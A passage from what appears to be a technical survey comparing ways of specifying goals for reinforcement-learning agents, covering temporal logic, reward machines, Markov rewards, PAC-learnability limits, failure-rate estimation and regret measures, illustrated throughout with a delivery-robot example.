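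| No delivery, no scuff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No delivery, scuff | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither formula separates all four outcomes. A weighted sum of formulas, with 10 for the delivery and −1 for the scuff, would separate them, but that sum is a trajectory utility, not a formula. Someone must also choose the weights, which Littman and colleagues regard as a real difficulty because it is hard to assign a meaningful number to a scuffed wall.

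LTL can express counts up to a fixed number. For example, ◇(corridor ∧ ○(office ∧ ◇(corridor ∧ ○office))) means that the robot enters the office from the corridor at least twice. But Pierre Wolper proved in 1983 that no LTL formula can require the robot to be in the office at every even-numbered step while allowing it to be anywhere at the odd-numbered steps.

To see why, consider trajectories on which the robot is in the office at every step except step i. The requirement holds if i is odd and fails if i is even. Each "next" in a formula lets it refer to one step further ahead, and Wolper showed that a formula with n of them has the same truth value for every i above n. Since one of n + 1 and n + 2 is odd and the other is even, the formula must be wrong for one of them. A reward machine needs only two internal states to keep track of odd and even steps.

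### Tasks that depend on two choices at once

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, is that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. To test it, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separated what a task is from how a designer conveys it to an agent. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories of some fixed length, and for each kind they found tasks that no Markov reward captures.

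Their smallest example has two states and two actions. To adapt it for the robot, suppose a red door and a green door connect two rooms, and the robot goes through one of them at every step. Either door leads to the other room, so the choice never affects which room the robot is in later. A policy assigns a door to each room, so there are four policies. Every policy is acceptable except "green in both rooms".

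Under a Markov reward, the value of a policy is the sum of two parts, one for the door it uses in the first room and one for the door it uses in the second. This means that

V(red, green) + V(green, red) = V(red, red) + V(green, green).

If the three acceptable policies have the same value, then by the equation "green in both" has that value too, so no Markov reward can make exactly these three policies optimal. But if the acceptable policies only need to rank above the unacceptable one, a reward of 1 for every red door works.

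Some tasks can't meet even this weaker requirement. Suppose the robot should use different doors in the two rooms. The equation has the two acceptable policies on the left and the two unacceptable ones on the right. The sums are equal, so the acceptable policies cannot both rank above the unacceptable ones. Subramani and colleagues adapt this case to show that LTL and reward machines can express rankings that Markov rewards can't. The formula □((red → ○green) ∧ (green → ○red)) requires the robot to change doors every time. A reward machine can track the last door used and give a reward of 1 for each change, so a robot that alternates gets a return of 9 and one that always repeats the same door gets 0.

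A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the problem is how the state is described. If the state includes the last door used, an ordinary Markov reward function can reward each change of door. This is a good reply here, and LTL2Action used the same remedy when it gave its agent the rewritten formula. But it doesn't answer the storeroom example, where the state already contains everything relevant.

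Abel and colleagues also gave algorithms that take any finite environment and any task of their three kinds, and either construct a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists. The algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

### Several rewards at once, and risk

Designers often have more than one aim. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single Markov reward can replace several rewards and a rule for combining them. Among the rules they consider are:

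| Rule | How it ranks policies |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first reward, using the second only to break ties |
| Max-min | By whichever reward the policy does worst on |
| Targets | By how many rewards reach their targets |
| Constraint | By the first reward until it reaches a target, then by the second |

They prove that a single Markov reward can replace the combination only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighted sum of the rewards. This excludes all four rules except in trivial cases, such as when one reward is always the lowest. The theorem resembles a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that if a group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

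The max-min rule can't always be expressed as a single Markov reward. Suppose a robot sorts one letter at each step, either for Ann or for Bob, and each person gets a reward of 1 when the letter is theirs, with γ = 0.9. If the robot only serves Ann, the returns are 10 for her and 0 for Bob. If it only serves Bob, they are 0 and 10. If it tosses a coin for each letter, the expected returns are 5 and 5, and the max-min rule ranks this policy first. Under any single Markov reward, the coin-tossing policy's expected return is the average of the other two policies' returns, so it can't exceed both.

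Measuring general ability involves the same choice, with goals in place of Ann and Bob. We can average over goals, which is a weighted sum, or take the worst case, which is a max-min rule.

Risk causes a related problem, because a cautious owner may prefer a certain total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. If the function is the square root, the certain 5 has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66.

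A trajectory utility can be the square root of the total reward. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward cannot express this, because the only increasing transformations of the return it can reproduce are rescaling and adding a constant. Suppose each delivery adds 1 to the total reward, without discounting. The first delivery raises the square root of the total by 1, but the second raises it by only about 0.41. A Markov reward assigns the same value to a transition however many deliveries came before it.

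### When preferences reduce to a reward

Instead of collecting counterexamples, one can ask what kind of preferences a Markov reward always represents. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, first fix what the hypothesis means with four assumptions. Given these, they prove that it holds if and only if the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, four of these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for choices among gambles:

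- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture is worse than B.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, A stays better when one mixes both with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

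For gambles over a finite number of trajectories, these four axioms yield a utility function over whole trajectories. The fifth axiom therefore has to justify splitting that utility into a sum of rewards for the trajectory's parts. An owner who wants exactly one delivery can satisfy the first four axioms, but the value of a second delivery depends on whether the first has happened.

Subramani and colleagues point out that Bowling and colleagues allow the discount factor to vary between transitions, as do two other papers that derive Markov rewards from axioms. The result therefore doesn't show that the usual constant discount factor is enough.

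*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concludes that anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms. These axioms exclude incomparable goals, where neither option is better and the two aren't equally good, and incommensurable goals, which have no common scale. For instance, a reward cannot exactly express the preference of an owner who would accept no risk of injury, however many deliveries were offered in exchange.

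### What expected trajectory utility cannot express

Trajectory utility also has limits, which come from taking an average. Suppose the robot chooses once between routes A and B. Its owner wants it to take A with probability at least one half, and doesn't care about any increase beyond that.

Let a and b be the utilities of the two routes. The owner prefers "always A" to "always B", so a is greater than b. But the owner is indifferent between "always A" and tossing a coin, so a equals (a + b)/2, which implies a = b. So no trajectory utility produces this ranking.

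The failure rate that Richens and colleagues use sets a required probability of success, and an agent gets no extra credit for exceeding it. The probability of success is the expected value of a utility function over trajectories, but the pass-or-fail verdict generally isn't.

A preference for predictability leads to the same difficulty. Suppose the owner doesn't mind which route the robot takes but dislikes it choosing at random. Then a = b, so the coin toss must have the same utility and can't rank below either route. Some learning methods add a reward term that depends on how random the policy is. This term can express the preference because it applies to the policy's probabilities rather than the resulting trajectory.

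Finally, suppose the owner ranks policies by their probability of avoiding injury and uses the expected number of deliveries only to break ties. If both quantities can vary freely, no method of giving each policy a single score produces this ranking, even if the score doesn't have to be an expected value. Each probability of avoiding injury would need its own range of scores, entirely above the ranges for all lower probabilities. Each range would contain a rational number that no other range contains. But there would be a range for every real number between 0 and 1, and there are more of those than there are rational numbers.

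Subramani and colleagues themselves raise the objection that these preferences are unreasonable. The threshold violates independence because "always A" is better than "always B", but is no longer better once each is mixed equally with "always A". The strict priority for safety violates continuity because adding any chance of injury makes a safe delivery worse than a safe outcome without a delivery. If only finitely many trajectories are possible and the owner cares only about their probabilities, every ranking that a trajectory utility can't produce violates continuity or independence.

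The objection is fairly strong for predictability. An owner usually dislikes random routes because people then bump into the robot or wait in the wrong place. If the trajectory records these events, a trajectory utility can penalise them directly. The objection is weaker for the threshold in a capability test, which isn't meant to represent anyone's preferences about outcomes. A tester may want to know whether an agent is reliable enough, which can't be determined from an expected utility without a cut-off.

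### What an agent could have done

Some instructions concern what an agent is able to do. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start". Whether a robot complies depends on what it could have done as well as on what it did.

No LTL formula can express "the robot can reach the office". Suppose a robot waits in the corridor forever in two buildings, one with a working office door and one with the doorway bricked up. The two trajectories are identical, so every formula has the same truth value in both buildings. Any utility function over trajectories also gives them the same value, so it can't express the property either. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards typically can't formalise modal tasks either.

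Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in the 1990s, can express such abilities. It adds the name of a group of players before a temporal formula. For example, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩φ means that the robot has a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other players do. Whether ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩φ is true in a state depends on all the trajectories that could follow from that state.

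| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩◇office | The robot can get to the office |
| ⟨⟨robot, caretaker⟩⟩◇office | The robot and the caretaker can together get the robot to the office |
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩□⟨⟨robot⟩⟩◇mail | The robot can act so that it always remains able to return to the mail room |

The first formula is true in the corridor with a perfectly reliable office door and false in the one with the bricked-up doorway. With the sticking door, its truth depends on how chance is treated. If chance counts as another player, the door might stick forever, so the robot can't guarantee success. Probabilistic versions of the logic replace the guarantee with a probability threshold. In the original building, for example, a robot in the mail room has a strategy that satisfies ○○office with probability at least 0.8.

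For a single known building, the new logic is often unnecessary. If the storeroom is the only room the robot can't leave, "always be able to return" amounts to □¬storeroom. But this translation depends on which rooms the robot can leave. If someone repairs the storeroom lock and the office lock breaks, the formula forbids the wrong room, while "always be able to return" still expresses the intended requirement.

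A statement that a robot can do something also doesn't imply that it will do it when asked. In the standard version of the logic, a strategy may use any information in the state, so a robot in front of a safe "can" open it if some sequence of digits works, even if the robot doesn't know the code. The definition of Richens and colleagues separately measures what is possible, using the highest probability of success that any policy achieves, and what the agent does with the goal it receives, using the agent's own probability of success.

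### Limits of the comparison

Subramani and colleagues rank only stationary policies, although many LTL goals require memory. Their counterexamples still hold when policies with memory are included, because a formalism that can't rank the stationary policies correctly can't correctly rank a larger set that contains them. The simple proofs that place trajectory utility above the other four formalisms, and reward machines above Markov rewards, also hold, so the order of those five formalisms stays the same.

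For stationary policies, the expected discounted number of times each transition occurs determines the probabilities of all trajectories, so rankings based on these numbers can reproduce anything a reward machine can express. This fails for policies with memory. In the building with two doors, one robot might toss a coin at the start and always use the door colour it picks, while another tosses a coin at every step. Both use each door equally often on average, but a reward machine that rewards each change of colour gives the first robot 0 and the second 4.5.

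The theorem of Richens and colleagues is also restricted to finite environments. This restriction leaves open how the formalisms compare when a robot's position or speed can take infinitely many values.

Comparing whole rankings of policies is a demanding test. A Markov reward can always make one chosen stationary, deterministic policy optimal, for instance by rewarding the agent whenever it does what that policy would do. Skalse and Abate, like Subramani and colleagues, defend the stricter test on the grounds that training rarely finds an optimal policy, so a reward that ranks the imperfect policies wrongly may steer the agent towards a bad one. Many of the differences between formalisms disappear for an agent that does find an optimal policy.

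Measuring ability, however, takes more than a correct ranking of policies, because failure rates and regret depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores. For example, squaring every probability of success leaves the ranking unchanged, but an agent that was 10 per cent short of a perfect score is now 19 per cent short.

A goal that can be expressed may also still be impractical to train for. Subramani and colleagues prove that any utility function over trajectories can be written as a function of a single discounted return. For example, with a discount factor of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for each red door and 0 for each green one, the sequence red, green, red, red gives a return that begins 1.011. The digits record the entire trajectory, so a suitable function can assign any utility to each return. But that function may have to depend on the hundredth digit, and ordinary computer arithmetic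 keeps only about 16 digits.

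## Learning and checking goal achievement from finite experience

A finite run can't always show whether an agent achieves a goal, even when the goal is easy to state. If the delivery robot hasn't reached the office after a million steps, it may still reach it on the next step, so the run doesn't refute ◇office. A million steps outside the charging room don't establish □¬charging either, because the robot may enter it later.

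Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted temporal-logic formulas into classes in 1987, and the classes differ in what a finite run can show:

| Class | Example | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | ○○office | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantee | ◇office | Yes | No |
| Safety | □¬charging | No | Yes |
| Recurrence | □◇office | No | No |
| Persistence | ◇□office | No | No |

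A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps always determine whether it is true. For ○○office, two steps are enough. Finitary formulas are the only ones an agent can learn to satisfy with a guarantee.

### A ranking that flips

Suppose the robot is in a corridor next to a storeroom it must never enter. The floor may slope slightly, so that each time the robot waits, it slides into the storeroom with probability p. The robot can instead cross to the mail room, where it is safe forever. Crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in the storeroom.

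Changing the transition probability p from 0 to 0.000001 turns waiting forever from the best policy into the worst. If p is 0, waiting forever satisfies □¬storeroom with probability 1, while crossing satisfies it with probability 0.9. If p is 0.000001, a robot that waits forever is certain to slide into the storeroom eventually, so waiting has a success probability of 0, and crossing still has 0.9.

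The robot can't reliably learn from experience which case it is in. Even on the sloping floor, it has a 99 per cent chance of waiting 10,000 steps without sliding once. From those steps it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.0003. That would be a good estimate for most purposes, but here the robot needs to know whether p is exactly 0.

The example simplifies one that Littman and colleagues gave as a reason not to use ordinary LTL for learning agents. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the original example to show that safety goals are not robust. They call a goal robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model is always nearly the best in the real environment. Discounted rewards have this property. If a goal lacks it, an agent whose world model has only a tiny error can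 still plan disastrously.

### No fixed number of samples is enough

A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) for a goal if, after a known number of samples N, it returns with probability at least 1 − β a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best. N may depend on ε, β, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

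Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm with N polynomial in 1/ε, 1/β and the numbers of states and actions if and only if it is finitary.

The proof uses a pair of environments. Adapted to the robot, these are two buildings, A and B, each with a hall that has a red door and a green door. One door leads to the office and the other to a storeroom that locks behind the robot. The red door leads to the office in A, and the green door does in B. Both doors are stiff, so each attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot in the hall. The goal is ◇office.

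In each building, a robot that always tries the correct door succeeds with probability 1. But any single policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1, because the first door to open leads to the office in exactly one of them. Every policy's success probability is therefore at least 1/2 below the best possible in at least one building.

Until a door opens, the learner sees the same thing in both buildings and can only guess. The probability that no door opens in N attempts is (1 − p)^N. From this, Yang and colleagues derive that a PAC algorithm needs at least

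log(2β) / log(1 − p)

samples. For β = 0.1, that is 16 attempts if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Whatever N an algorithm promises, there is a pair of buildings for which it is too small. The bound holds even if the learner can try any action in any room without having to walk there.

To extend this to every formula that isn't finitary, Yang and colleagues look for a repeating sequence of events that satisfies the formula if it continues forever, but can still turn into a violation after any number of repetitions. Waiting in the mail room is an example for □¬charging. For other formulas they use the reverse, a sequence that violates the formula if it continues forever but can still turn into success. They then relabel the rooms in the two buildings so that satisfying the formula again amounts to choosing the right door.

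Alur and colleagues, who worked on the problem at the same time, prove that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety goals, and their proof also adapts to "eventually" goals. Their result is narrower than that of Yang and colleagues because it rules out an algorithm for the class as a whole, while Yang and colleagues cover each non-finitary formula separately. But it is also broader, since it excludes any bound that ignores the transition probabilities, polynomial or not. The doors example also supports this stronger conclusion, because the required number of attempts grows without limit as p approaches 0.

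Yang and colleagues also ran fifteen combinations of published reward schemes and learning methods on an environment like the hall, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and on a grid world. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a nearly optimal policy nine times out of ten. Such algorithms still often work well in practice. Alur and colleagues suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible but is not assumed in a theorem about all environments.

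### Why discounted rewards are easier

With a discount factor γ below 1, rewards in the distant future hardly affect the return. If every reward has absolute value at most 1, the rewards from step t onwards contribute at most γ^t/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, keeping this contribution within a tolerance of 0.01 requires 0.99^t to be at most 0.0001, which first happens at t = 917, so the learner can ignore rewards from that step onwards. With the same tolerance, it needs to consider only 66 steps for γ = 0.9, but 11,508 for γ = 0.999.

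The tolerance of 0.01 is strict, because with γ = 0.99 the return can be as high as 100. If an error of 1 per cent of that maximum were acceptable, 459 steps would be enough.

On the sloping floor, suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays out of the storeroom, and can't leave the storeroom once it enters. With γ = 0.99, waiting has an expected return of 100 if p is 0 and 99.99 if p is one in a million, compared with 90 for crossing. Waiting remains better until p reaches about 0.0011. Near that point the two returns are almost equal, so a robot that misjudges p slightly loses very little expected return.

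*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the idea beyond discounted sums. An objective is continuous if any two trajectories that agree for long enough have nearly the same value. The formula ◇office is not continuous, because two trajectories can agree for a million steps and still have values 0 and 1.

The discounted reward is easier to learn because maximizing it is a different problem from maximizing the probability of reaching the goal. Alur and colleagues prove that no method of translating "eventually" goals into discounted rewards, even with a reward machine, preserves the best policies for all transition probabilities. For any choice of rewards, some transition probabilities make the reliable route to the goal so slow that a quicker but less reliable route has a higher return.

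### Remedies that change the goal

The simplest remedy is a deadline. "Reach the office within 100 steps" is finitary, so Yang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that an agent can learn it. The formula is long in plain LTL, but some specification languages have a short notation for it. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the known bound on the number of samples grows with a mixture of H³ and H⁴, where H is the deadline, so doubling the deadline multiplies the bound by up to 16. A deadline also changes the meaning of the goal. Nothing that happens after step 100 counts, so a robot that always arrives at step 101 fails completely.

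Littman and colleagues proposed *geometric LTL*, in which each temporal operator expires with a fixed probability at every step. With an expiry probability of 0.01, the geometric version of □¬storeroom requires the robot to stay out of the storeroom for a random number of steps, 100 on average. The table shows the probability that waiting succeeds under each of the three versions of the goal. Crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 under all of them.

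| Probability of sliding, p | Never enter | Stay out for 100 steps | Geometric, expiry 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.497 |

In the last column, an error of 0.0001 in the estimate of p changes the score by at most 0.01, so a moderately accurate estimate is enough. The scores equal the discounted returns from the previous example divided by 100. Littman and colleagues describe geometric LTL as a generalisation of discounting, in which a constant chance of expiry has the same effect as the discount factor.

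Unlike a plain reward function, geometric LTL can record that a violation has already happened. Suppose one route to the office is certain to scuff a wall once, while another carries a 30 per cent chance that the robot gets permanently stuck against the wall. An owner who wants the best chance of a delivery without a scuff prefers the second route. With a reward of 1 for arriving and a discount factor of 0.8, the robot won't choose that route whatever the penalty for touching the wall, because a stuck robot incurs the penalty at every step. The geometric version of ¬scuff U office fails at the first contact and later contacts don't count, so the second route scores higher.

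Geometric LTL also requires less memory than a deadline. With a deadline, the best action may depend on how many steps remain, so the agent has to count them. A geometric window has the same expected length left at every step until it expires, so the agent doesn't need to count. But it still changes the goal. "Return to the office again and again, forever" now applies only for a random, finite time, so a robot can satisfy it even if it stops returning afterwards.

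Other methods replace the formula with a substitute that approaches it as a parameter approaches a limit. In one such method, which Alur and colleagues describe, the agent moves to a final "success" state with probability 1 − λ each time the formula's automaton reaches an accepting state. If λ is close enough to 1, the best policy for the substitute is also the best for the formula. How close λ must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so in practice users pick a large value and hope it is large enough. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, criticises earlier methods with optimality guarantees for leaving it unclear how to choose such settings and for needing too many samples.

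### Remedies that keep the goal

One can keep the formula unchanged by assuming more about the environment. Suppose the robot knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If it waits in the corridor for 459 steps without sliding, it can conclude that the floor is level, because a sloping floor would have made it slide at least once with 99 per cent probability. If the known minimum is one in a million, the same conclusion takes about 4.6 million steps. The designer of a simulated building can look up the minimum in the code. For a real building, someone has to guess it, and the guarantee can fail if the guess is too high.

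It can also help to know which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities. On the sloping floor this is all the robot needs, because any chance of sliding means that waiting forever will fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) explains how to split any LTL goal into two parts. The first is to find the situations from which the agent can succeed with certainty, and these depend only on which transitions are possible. The second is to maximise the probability of reaching one of these situations, which also depends on the transition probabilities.

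Because of the second part, knowing the possible transitions doesn't limit the number of samples needed. Suppose each stiff door can lead to either room once it opens. The right door leads to the office nine times in ten, and the wrong door one time in ten. Even if the robot knows all this, it can't learn anything about which door is right until one opens.

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) instead assumes a limit on the expected number of steps to the target, counting only runs that reach it. Its results cover games in which two players take turns. The bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε³ with a deadline and as 1/ε¹⁰ with the limit on expected steps, so halving the tolerance ε multiplies the first bound by about 8 and the second by about 1,000.

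Another option is to translate the formula into a limit-average reward, which has no discount. The translation is easy for a single "eventually" goal. A reward machine gives 0 for each step before the robot visits the office and 1 for each step after, so the expected long-run average equals the probability of reaching the office.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) proves that such a translation exists for every LTL formula, and shows that it needs memory. If the goal is to visit the office exactly once, a robot that does so and then waits in the mail room forever has the same long-run average reward as one that only waits there. Any Markov reward that makes the first robot optimal therefore makes the second optimal too.

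Even with memory, translating a formula into rewards isn't easy. If the robot were rewarded for □◇office whenever it was in a part of the building where it could keep returning to the office forever, it could get the full reward by shuttling between the corridor and the mail room without ever delivering anything. Le and colleagues therefore give the full long-run reward only to runs that settle into a particular loop that satisfies the formula.

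The translation doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, and it preserves the goal in the sense that every policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. However, it can't make the goal PAC-learnable, because limit-average rewards have the same problem as safety goals. Le and colleagues get a weaker guarantee by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. The learned policy's success probability approaches the best possible one, but nobody can say how many samples it will take to get close.

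Palasamudram and colleagues get a stronger result of this kind without using rewards. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2^k and learns a policy with a tolerance of 1/2^k. If the true minimum is 0.001, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards. Once the tolerance is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy within the tolerance is optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm eventually outputs only optimal policies. But when this starts depends on the minimum probability and the gap, which are both unknown, so a user can't tell whether the current policy is optimal.

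Under another weaker guarantee, the algorithm returns a policy and a limit on how far that policy is from the best. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 algorithm for "eventually" goals that does this after running for a fixed time. In the hall, before either door has opened, the only valid limit is 1, which holds for every policy.

### Estimating a failure rate

The theorems of Yang and Alur and their colleagues concern learning a good policy, whereas a tester wants to know how close a given agent comes to the best policy. A building like the hall shows that testing can be just as hard as learning, even under the conditions that Richens and colleagues impose.

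They require that the robot can get from every room to every other, so suppose the office and the storeroom both have exits to the hall. The goal ◇office is now easy, because a robot that tries the doors at random will reach the office with probability 1. But their set of goals also includes ⟨◇(office or storeroom), ○office⟩, which means "the first time you are in either room, be in the office on the next step". A robot that enters the office first can achieve this by waiting there, but one that enters the storeroom first fails because it can't reach the office in one step.

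A robot that always tries the red door therefore has a failure rate of 0 on this goal in building A and 1 in building B. Suppose a tester watches it for a million steps and p is one in a hundred million. There is a 99 per cent chance that the door in building A stays shut for the whole test, which makes the records from the two buildings identical. Any failure rate the tester then reports is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the buildings. A longer test doesn't solve the problem, because p could be even smaller. So without further assumptions, a tester can't in general estimate a failure rate over unbounded "eventually" goals from interaction alone.

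For "always" goals, the tester needs to know whether the floor slopes, as well as how often the robot succeeds, to work out its failure rate, because the slope changes the best possible score. If a robot that crosses succeeds 90 per cent of the time, its failure rate is 0.1 on a level floor and 0 on a sloping one.

Finite tests can still show that an agent is good at a particular "eventually" goal. If it reaches the office in 950 of 1,000 independent runs, its success probability is at least about 0.94, with 95 per cent confidence. No agent can have a success probability above 1, so the failure rate on that goal is at most about 0.06. The other 50 runs might have succeeded if they had gone on longer, which could only lower the failure rate. For an "always" goal, finite runs can reveal violations but can't give a lower limit on the probability of success without a further assumption.

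Adding a deadline to the goal lets a tester estimate both the agent's success probability and the best possible one, but the resulting failure rate is for a different goal. If the minimum transition probability is known, the tester can keep the original goal, but the test may be very long. These limits don't affect Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues, which states what follows if an agent has a given failure rate. For their experiment, they generated the environment, so they could calculate the best possible scores from its transition probabilities instead of estimating them.

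## The same agents scored in both ways

A tester who knows every transition probability still has to choose how to score the agents, and that choice can decide which agent ranks first. For example, two hypothetical delivery robots carry parcels from a mail room to an office. Robot A takes a careful route of 100 steps and delivers with probability 0.95, while Robot B takes a short cut of 5 steps and delivers with probability 0.80. When a delivery fails, the parcel falls down a lift shaft and stays there.

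Under the formula ◇delivered ("at some point, the parcel is in the office"), A ranks first, with a score of 0.95 to B's 0.80. If the agents are instead scored by a reward of 1 for the delivery and a discount factor of 0.98, B ranks first. A's score is then 0.95 × 0.98^100, or about 0.13, and B's is 0.80 × 0.98^5, or about 0.72.

Neither ranking is a mistake. The formula suits a delivery that only has to arrive, such as a parcel of spare keys, and the discounted reward suits one that should arrive soon, such as somebody's lunch. The differences in expressive power that Subramani and colleagues found don't explain the disagreement, since each formalism can rank either robot first. With a discount factor above about 0.9982, the reward also ranks A first; at 0.999, A scores 0.86 and the other robot scores 0.80.

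A formula with a deadline can rank B first. "Delivered within H steps" can be written in LTL with nested "next" operators, as delivered ∨ ○(delivered ∨ ○(…)), and the scores depend on H as follows:

| Deadline H | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 99 steps | 0 | 0.80 |
| 100 steps or more | 0.95 | 0.80 |

With a deadline of 50 steps, B scores better under both the formula and the discounted reward. But the formula gives a robot that arrives at step 50 as much credit as one that arrives at step 5, while the discounted reward gives it less.

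Discounting has the same effect as a constant chance of expiry, so the discounted reward is an average over deadlines, and the discount factor determines how much weight each deadline gets. Suppose the customer cancels the order with probability 0.02 at every step. In 10 per cent of cases the cancellation comes too early for either robot, in 77 per cent it comes between B's arrival and A's, and in 13 per cent it comes too late to affect either. B can therefore succeed in 90 per cent of cases and A in 13 per cent. Multiplying these by 0.80 and 0.95 respectively gives the same 0.72 and 0.13 as before.

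A and B behave the same way whatever the deadline, so they are poor examples of general agents. If theirs are the only two routes, a robot that takes the long one for keys and the short cut for lunch is optimal at both errands. Such a robot scores better than either under the definition of Richens and colleagues, because their set of goals includes some deadlines. A delivered parcel stays in the office, so "delivered within 50 steps" is equivalent to "in the office 50 steps from now", a single sequence of depth 50. A's shortfall on this goal is 1, while B's shortfall on the goal without a deadline is only 0.16. B is the better robot when each robot is judged by the goal it does worse on, although it ranks second on ◇delivered alone.

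### Adding nine to every utility

In an earlier example, the robot satisfied ○○office with probability 0.6 when the best possible was 0.8, a shortfall of 25 per cent. Suppose the owner adds 9 to the formula's utilities of 0 and 1. This changes no preference, because every policy gains exactly 9, but the robot now has an expected utility of 9.6 against a best of 9.8. Its shortfall is about 2 per cent. The table compares three measures under this and other changes that leave the owner's preferences the same:

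| Utility of failure and success | Robot | Best | Regret | Regret ÷ best | Regret ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 and 10 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| −1 and 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.25 |

The last row shows that a bound of the form (1 − δ) × best can become impossible to meet. With δ = 0.1, the bound requires an expected utility of at least −0.18, but the best robot achieves only −0.2.

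*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) identifies both weaknesses. Multiplying the rewards changes plain regret, and adding a constant changes regret divided by the best value, so the paper defines a "proportional regret" that neither operation affects. Regret divided by the difference between the best and worst policies' values, as in the last column, has the same property. The worst possible robot never goes near the office and has a value of 0 under the first utilities and 9 under the third, so the calculation is 0.2/0.8 under both.

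Reversing the sign of a reward function changes a policy's proportional regret from 0.25 to 0.75, because the best and worst policies change places. An agent that can't find out which of the two reward functions its owner intends must therefore have a regret of at least one half on one of them. This limit doesn't apply to a goal-conditioned agent, because it receives the goal.

*STARC* (2023), which studies how to measure the difference between reward functions, divides regret by the range of returns in its experiments. It finds the worst policy by optimising for the negative of the reward function. If the range is zero, every policy is equally good and the regret is zero, so the method divides by 1 instead.

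A drawback of this approach is that the score depends on the worst thing an agent could do. Suppose the best policy in a building has an expected utility of 10, switching off at once gives 0, and ramming a wall at every step gives −10. A robot that switches off at once has a normalised regret of 0.5. If the caretaker pads the wall so that ramming it no longer lowers utility, the worst value rises to 0 and the same robot's regret rises to 1. If instead someone leaves matches in the corridor, and starting a fire would give −990, the robot's regret falls to 0.01. Adding one possible catastrophe gives nearly every ordinary robot a very good score, even though none of them has improved.

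Success probabilities avoid the problem because their zero point is fixed. A probability of 0 always means certain failure, so nobody can shift the scale by adding 9, and a percentage of the best probability has a definite meaning. That percentage can still mislead when the goal is easy. Suppose the best robot stays out of the charging room with probability 0.999 and another does so with probability 0.99. The second robot's probability is only 0.9 per cent below the best, but it enters the room ten times as often. For a safety goal, the ratio of failure probabilities may be more useful.

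Dividing by the range would not always improve the measure for probabilities, either. Nayebi's theorem in *What capable agents must know* relies on mistakes producing more regret in lopsided bets than in near coin-tosses. Dividing by the range would erase this difference. An agent that picks the 0.49 side of a bet over the 0.51 side would have a regret of 1, the same as one that bets against a certainty.

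### One failure in a thousand

Once there is a score for each goal, the tester has to combine them. Suppose three robots take a test of 1,000 goals:

| Robot | Worst shortfall | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect on 999 goals, always fails the other | 1 | 0.001 |
| 20 per cent below the best on every goal | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always fails every goal | 1 | 1 |

The nearly perfect robot is no better than the useless one when both are judged by their worst case. *World Models in Pieces* objects to worst-case guarantees for this reason. A single badly understood transition can ruin the guarantee even if the agent's successful runs never use it. Lu and colleagues give the example of web tasks, where success often depends on one step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, and errors elsewhere may not matter.

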